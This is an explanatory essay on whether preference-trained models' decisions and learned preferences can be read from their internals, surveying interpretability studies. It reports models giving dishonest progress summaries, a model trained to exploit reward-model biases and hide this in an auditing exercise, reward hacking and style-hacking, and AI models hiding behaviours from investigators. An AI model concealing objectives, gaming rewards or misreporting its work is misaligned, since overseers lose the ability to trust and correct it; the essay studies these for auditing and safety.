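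Much of what a model does bypasses this reportable part. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Its report depended on a different internal state from the one that controlled its writing. A loan model could have the same fault if "debts" were on its list of reportable words but a postcode influenced the decision by another route. Asking the model for its reasons would not reveal the postcode's influence, even if the model reported everything on the list.

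Post-training changed what was on the list. In one prompt, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said that the pain was gone. While the post-trained model was still processing the sentence, its list included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's list had words like "pain" and "feels". The base model already had reportable content of this kind, but after post-training, more of it consisted of the assistant's own reactions. This could make a model easier to monitor, though the comparison covers all of post-training and can't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

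These reactions did not always appear in the model's responses. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then made it begin a response by choosing the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent on its list, much more so than in the base model. Yet in 88% of cases it argued sensibly for the option it had been made to choose, and the response showed no sign of the objection.

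Another experiment suggests that training on text can shape a model's internal content. The team interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give reflections based on Anthropic's constitution. They then tested it without interruptions on cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more prominent inside the model, and removing the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. Although this was supervised training without any comparisons, the result weakens the general claim that training on what a model writes leaves its internal computation unchanged.

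The method is limited as a check on a model's explanations. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to people. A harmful habit might also become so automatic that it never appears in them.

### From an inserted word to a loan decision

Detecting an inserted vector is very different from explaining a loan refusal. The mechanism in Gemma responds when activations depart from what is normal in the context. If a loan model has learned to mark down applicants from certain postcodes, doing so is part of its normal operation. The model could therefore correctly answer "no" when asked whether it detects anything unusual, even if the postcode lowered an applicant's chances.

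Naming a concept wouldn't be enough either, because the bank needs to know whether that concept changed the decision. A correct report of "late payments" shows only that the model represents them, as expected if they are in the application. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests that a model may be least reliable when explaining what caused its output, since it gave a made-up reason for a word that someone else had chosen.

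A more relevant experiment would insert a vector for late payments while a loan model reads applications from people who have always paid on time, then ask the model what influenced its decision. The vector would turn some approvals into refusals and leave other decisions unchanged. If the model cited late payments equally often in both groups, the vector might just be making it write about them. If it cited them mainly when the vector had changed the decision, its explanation would depend on the cause of the decision. Running the test on checkpoints from before and after DPO would show whether preference training helps. None of these studies did this, so the improvement they found at the DPO stage is evidence that preference training can make a model better at detecting a disturbance, but only weak evidence that it makes the model better at explaining its decisions.

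## Whether the learned preferences can be read

A bank that can't explain an individual refusal might still find out what its loan model learned from training in general. Suppose the people who compared refusal letters nearly always picked the ones that apologised. It would be useful for the bank to be able to read that preference in the comparisons, the reward model or the trained network.

Comparisons are hard to interpret because each records a choice without the reason for it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of students who choose Brown University over Penn State. Most people would assume that the students probably want small classes, rather than a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry formula does not include such judgments about which reasons are plausible. A reward model fitted with it can therefore attribute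 a choice to any difference between the options, and two long answers may differ in thousands of ways.

### Summarising the comparisons

One approach runs Constitutional AI backwards, starting from the comparisons and looking for written principles that would have produced them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) has a language model read each comparison and propose principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests it on all the comparisons. The principles that most often match the original choices form the final list. To check the list, the researchers have a language model use it to judge the comparisons again and count how often the model makes the original choice.

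Ordinary preferences are a poor test of such a list of principles, because a language model can guess many of them without it. On the AlpacaEval comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with people about equally often with and without the list. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels and extracted a new list from 65 of the reversed comparisons. On 65 others, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels with the new list and 27% without it, so the principles contained information about the data. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same list, so applying the principles also requires a capable enough model. The researchers call the list a "lossy" summary and note that other lists might fit the same choices.

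In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each of the two answers in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its content, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active for any one pair. A language model names each feature after reading five pairs in which that feature is strong, and the team discards names that don't fit other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

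The method distinguishes between what a model could learn from a dataset and what it does learn. For example, if both letters in every pair apologise, no number of comparisons will show whether the judges like apologies. A developer can check for this before paying anyone to compare the letters.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and found that some contradict one another. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. The answers that beat refusals often contained unsafe material. In an Anthropic dataset, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets and may not know that they are training a model on conflicting judgements.

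The features captured about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. This is impressive for so short a description, but the team had removed most questions with a correct answer, such as maths problems.

A readable feature can also mislead. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, the team concluded that these answers lost because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, not because the annotators disliked it. A reward model might still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

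The regression finds correlations, but the team also showed that one feature affected what a reward model learned. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and performance on other tests stayed about the same.

Researchers can also learn the reasons by asking the judges. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that when 50 people compared Chatbot Arena answers and were offered 21 categories of preference, they chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. But people may pick a plausible reason from a list without knowing what swayed them.

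Wojtowicz and colleagues asked people to correct a preference model while it was learning. After each choice, they saw in plain words what the model would infer from it, and could reject or change the inference. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, these corrections could make the model better at predicting later choices. This may be harder to do with chatbot answers, where the readable dimensions captured only 6% of the variation, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines.

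### Testing what a reward model rewards

A reward model may learn something other than what its judges intended. Researchers can test the model more directly than they can test people, because they can edit an answer and have the model score it again as often as they like.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. To test a reason, a second language model adds the trait it names to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. For example, if the proposed reason is that the higher-scoring of two refusal letters apologises, deleting the apology should lower that letter's score, and adding an apology to the other letter should raise its score.

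The team then trained the explainer with DPO, using reasons that passed both parts of the test as the preferred answers. For one reward model, this raised the share of reasons that passed from 32% to 48%. Preference training made explanations more faithful here because the preferences came from a test of faithfulness, although the explainer was describing another model, not itself. Across three reward models and three explainers, between 38% and 48% of the reasons passed after DPO, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. Some reasons may have failed only because the edit changed something else, such as leaving a letter sounding abrupt.

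He and colleagues used the explainer to look for traits that a reward model likes even though they do not improve an answer. From 50 pairs, they identified six such traits, including padding, repeating the user's details, sounding more certain, and using polished wording, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

They then trained the reward model on comparisons in which the worse answer had one of these traits. On a test of resistance to reward hacking, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of that gain came from extra training. The targeted data made more difference on a test of bias, where it raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it to 70.1%.

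DPO produces no separate reward model to test, but a researcher could edit answers in the same way and compare their scores under Rafailov and colleagues' formula.

### Comparing what a model learned with its feedback

The language model may not learn everything its reward model favours. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) was an early attempt to measure the difference. The researchers used a reward so simple that they knew exactly what the model should have learned. They trained three small models to continue film reviews, and based the reward on the words' total rating, using a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive).

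The team then tried to recover the ratings from the models' activations. They chose the five layers that training had changed most and used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. They measured how much the features changed when, for example, "That movie was great" replaced "That movie was okay", and trained a probe to predict each word's rating from these changes.

The probes usually distinguished positive words from negative ones, giving the correct sign to 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. They were much worse at measuring how positive or negative a word was. In one model, the probe gave "loved" a rating of 2.0, not far from its true rating of 2.9, but gave "precious" −0.81 when its true rating was 2.7. The correlation between the probes' ranking of words and the true ranking was between 0.02 and 0.09, and was statistically significant in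 only one of the three models.

These results could mean that the models had not learned the finer ratings, or that the probes failed to find them. The probe was more accurate for words that the model wrote often, which would make sense if the model had learned little about rare words.

In a cruder test, the team used DPO to train models to be either helpful and harmless or deliberately toxic. Probes were then at least 99.8% accurate at classifying text as the kind that training had rewarded or discouraged. But a model can probably tell toxic text from harmless text after pretraining alone, so without the same test on the model before DPO, the score is weak evidence of what the model learned from the feedback. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't explain how the features they found work together.

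### Training a model through named features

Instead of searching a trained network for changes, researchers can restrict training to changes they can read. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. They froze two of Google's chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and trained only a small adapter at one layer. For each token, the adapter can strengthen, weaken or leave alone each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary:

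x → x + D(v)

Here x is the activation, v is the adapter's list of changes to the features, and D is the part of the autoencoder that turns features back into activations. Most entries in v are zero. On average, the adapter changes 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger. Because the features have names, v is a readable record of how the training changes the model at each token.

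The team trained the adapters with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no frozen reference model, and compared them with models in which SimPO updated all the weights. In the 2B model, the adapter reduced the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 2.19. In the 9B model, the adapter reduced it from 6.09 to 2.46, which was lower than the 2.74 from full fine-tuning.

A language model classified the features by their descriptions. Style features concerned formatting and presentation, such as lists, punctuation and Markdown, and alignment features concerned honesty, safety and ethics. With the adapter, style features rose from 19% to about 50% of the active features in the smaller model, and from 12% to 42% in the larger. Alignment features fell from 23% to 13% in the smaller model and from 19% to 9% in the larger, partly because a larger share for style leaves less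 for everything else.

Ferrao and colleagues therefore switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the loss again. A higher loss means the model fits the preferences less well.

| Model | All changes on | Alignment changes off | Style changes off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 | 5.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 4.10 |

The adapters relied much more on style than on alignment. Switching off style features did about 37 times as much damage per feature as switching off alignment features in the smaller model, and nearly six times as much in the larger. The features that the smaller model's adapter strengthened most included those for dashes, paragraph beginnings and punctuation in code. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", because the training met its objective by changing presentation more than substance.

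The general finding about style is believable, since it agrees with the preference for formatting on Chatbot Arena and with the headings and lists that Tülu 3 added after DPO. It is less clear how well the adapter represents ordinary preference training. The first adapter had used style heavily, but when the team trained a new one for the 9B model that could not change the style features, the loss still fell to 2.62, almost as low as before and lower than with full training. With the same restriction, the smaller model's loss fell only to 3.90.

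The adapters also badly damaged the models. The 9B model's win rate on a test of open-ended answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 75.7% to zero. Full SimPO training left its maths accuracy at 77.8%, so the two kinds of training reached a similar loss in very different ways. The researchers suspect that, without a KL penalty, the adapter pushed style features to extremes. Blocking those features restored some of the 9B model's performance, but its win rate reached only 5.6%.

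An adapter at one layer also can't create features that the dictionary lacks, whereas ordinary post-training changes weights almost everywhere. Both models had already been post-trained, so they may have learned all they would about honesty before the experiment began. The study is therefore better evidence of what the comparisons reward than of how an ordinarily trained network changes to satisfy them.

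### Auditing a model for a planted objective

Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary model learned in training, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found everything important. Samuel Marks and colleagues (not the Marks who studied feedback patterns) dealt with this in 2025 by training an objective into a model and having teams of researchers look for it.

The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide it. To succeed, an investigator had to discover that the model was exploiting what it knew about reward models, not just notice a symptom such as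 its preference for chocolate in recipes.

Success in this exercise had depended on access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues reported a method that doesn't require that access in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. One turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model for text that allows an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

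The reward does not require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the team trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised large departures from that starting point. The finished versions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Text generated from a model's activations can reveal what the model learned in training. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The text from its activations kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, as though the model represented the user's real language as Russian. This led the team to search the supervised training data, where they found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

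For the audit, the team replaced the human investigators with AI agents. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the planted objective without access to any training data, even though the autoencoder was trained on general text that did not include the invented documents. Sparse autoencoders trained on similar text did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases of reward models. However, when agents could search the pretraining documents, they often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing.

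The text often includes false details. For a passage about Korean history, it might name a source that the passage never mentions. General themes are more reliable than specific claims, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. The text also depends on the choice of layer. At a later layer in the audited model, it mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The method also takes a lot of compute. Most of the training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and explaining a single activation takes about 500 tokens.

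A bank could therefore treat a mention of postcodes in such a text as a reason to test whether postcodes affect the model's decisions, but not as proof that they do. Success in the audit also doesn't guarantee success with preferences that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on narrowly trained behaviours vary with how the model was trained and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

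### Whether outputs are enough

Examining a model's activations is worth the effort only if it reveals more than questioning the model would. *AuditBench* (2026) compared the two approaches on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring to users. AI investigators succeeded most often with tools that helped them question the model, rather than tools for examining its activations.

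*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing how two models differ. In the simpler one, a language model reads both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, lists the differences, and summarises those that recur. In the other, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder reads the same answers, and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. The two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate on new prompts.

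Both methods showed that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's. The simpler method described a preference for organised information, while the feature-based method identified the symbols that form a table. A developer could use either method to compare checkpoints from before and after DPO.

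Neither method examined the activations of the models it compared, so this result doesn't show that examining a model's internals is pointless. Both methods failed with a model trained to assume its user was a woman. The assumption rarely affected the model's answers to ordinary prompts, so the methods had almost nothing to find. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could have revealed it. A loan model that had learned to mark down applications from certain postcodes would present the same difficulty if few test applications came from them.

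These tools work on models whether or not they have had preference training, and the faulty data behind the Russian answers came from supervised training. Preference training adds a record of choices and, in RLHF, a reward model that researchers can test, so a developer has more to examine than the finished model alone. But someone has to analyse this material, check the descriptions and share the results, because the training itself produces only a new set of weights.
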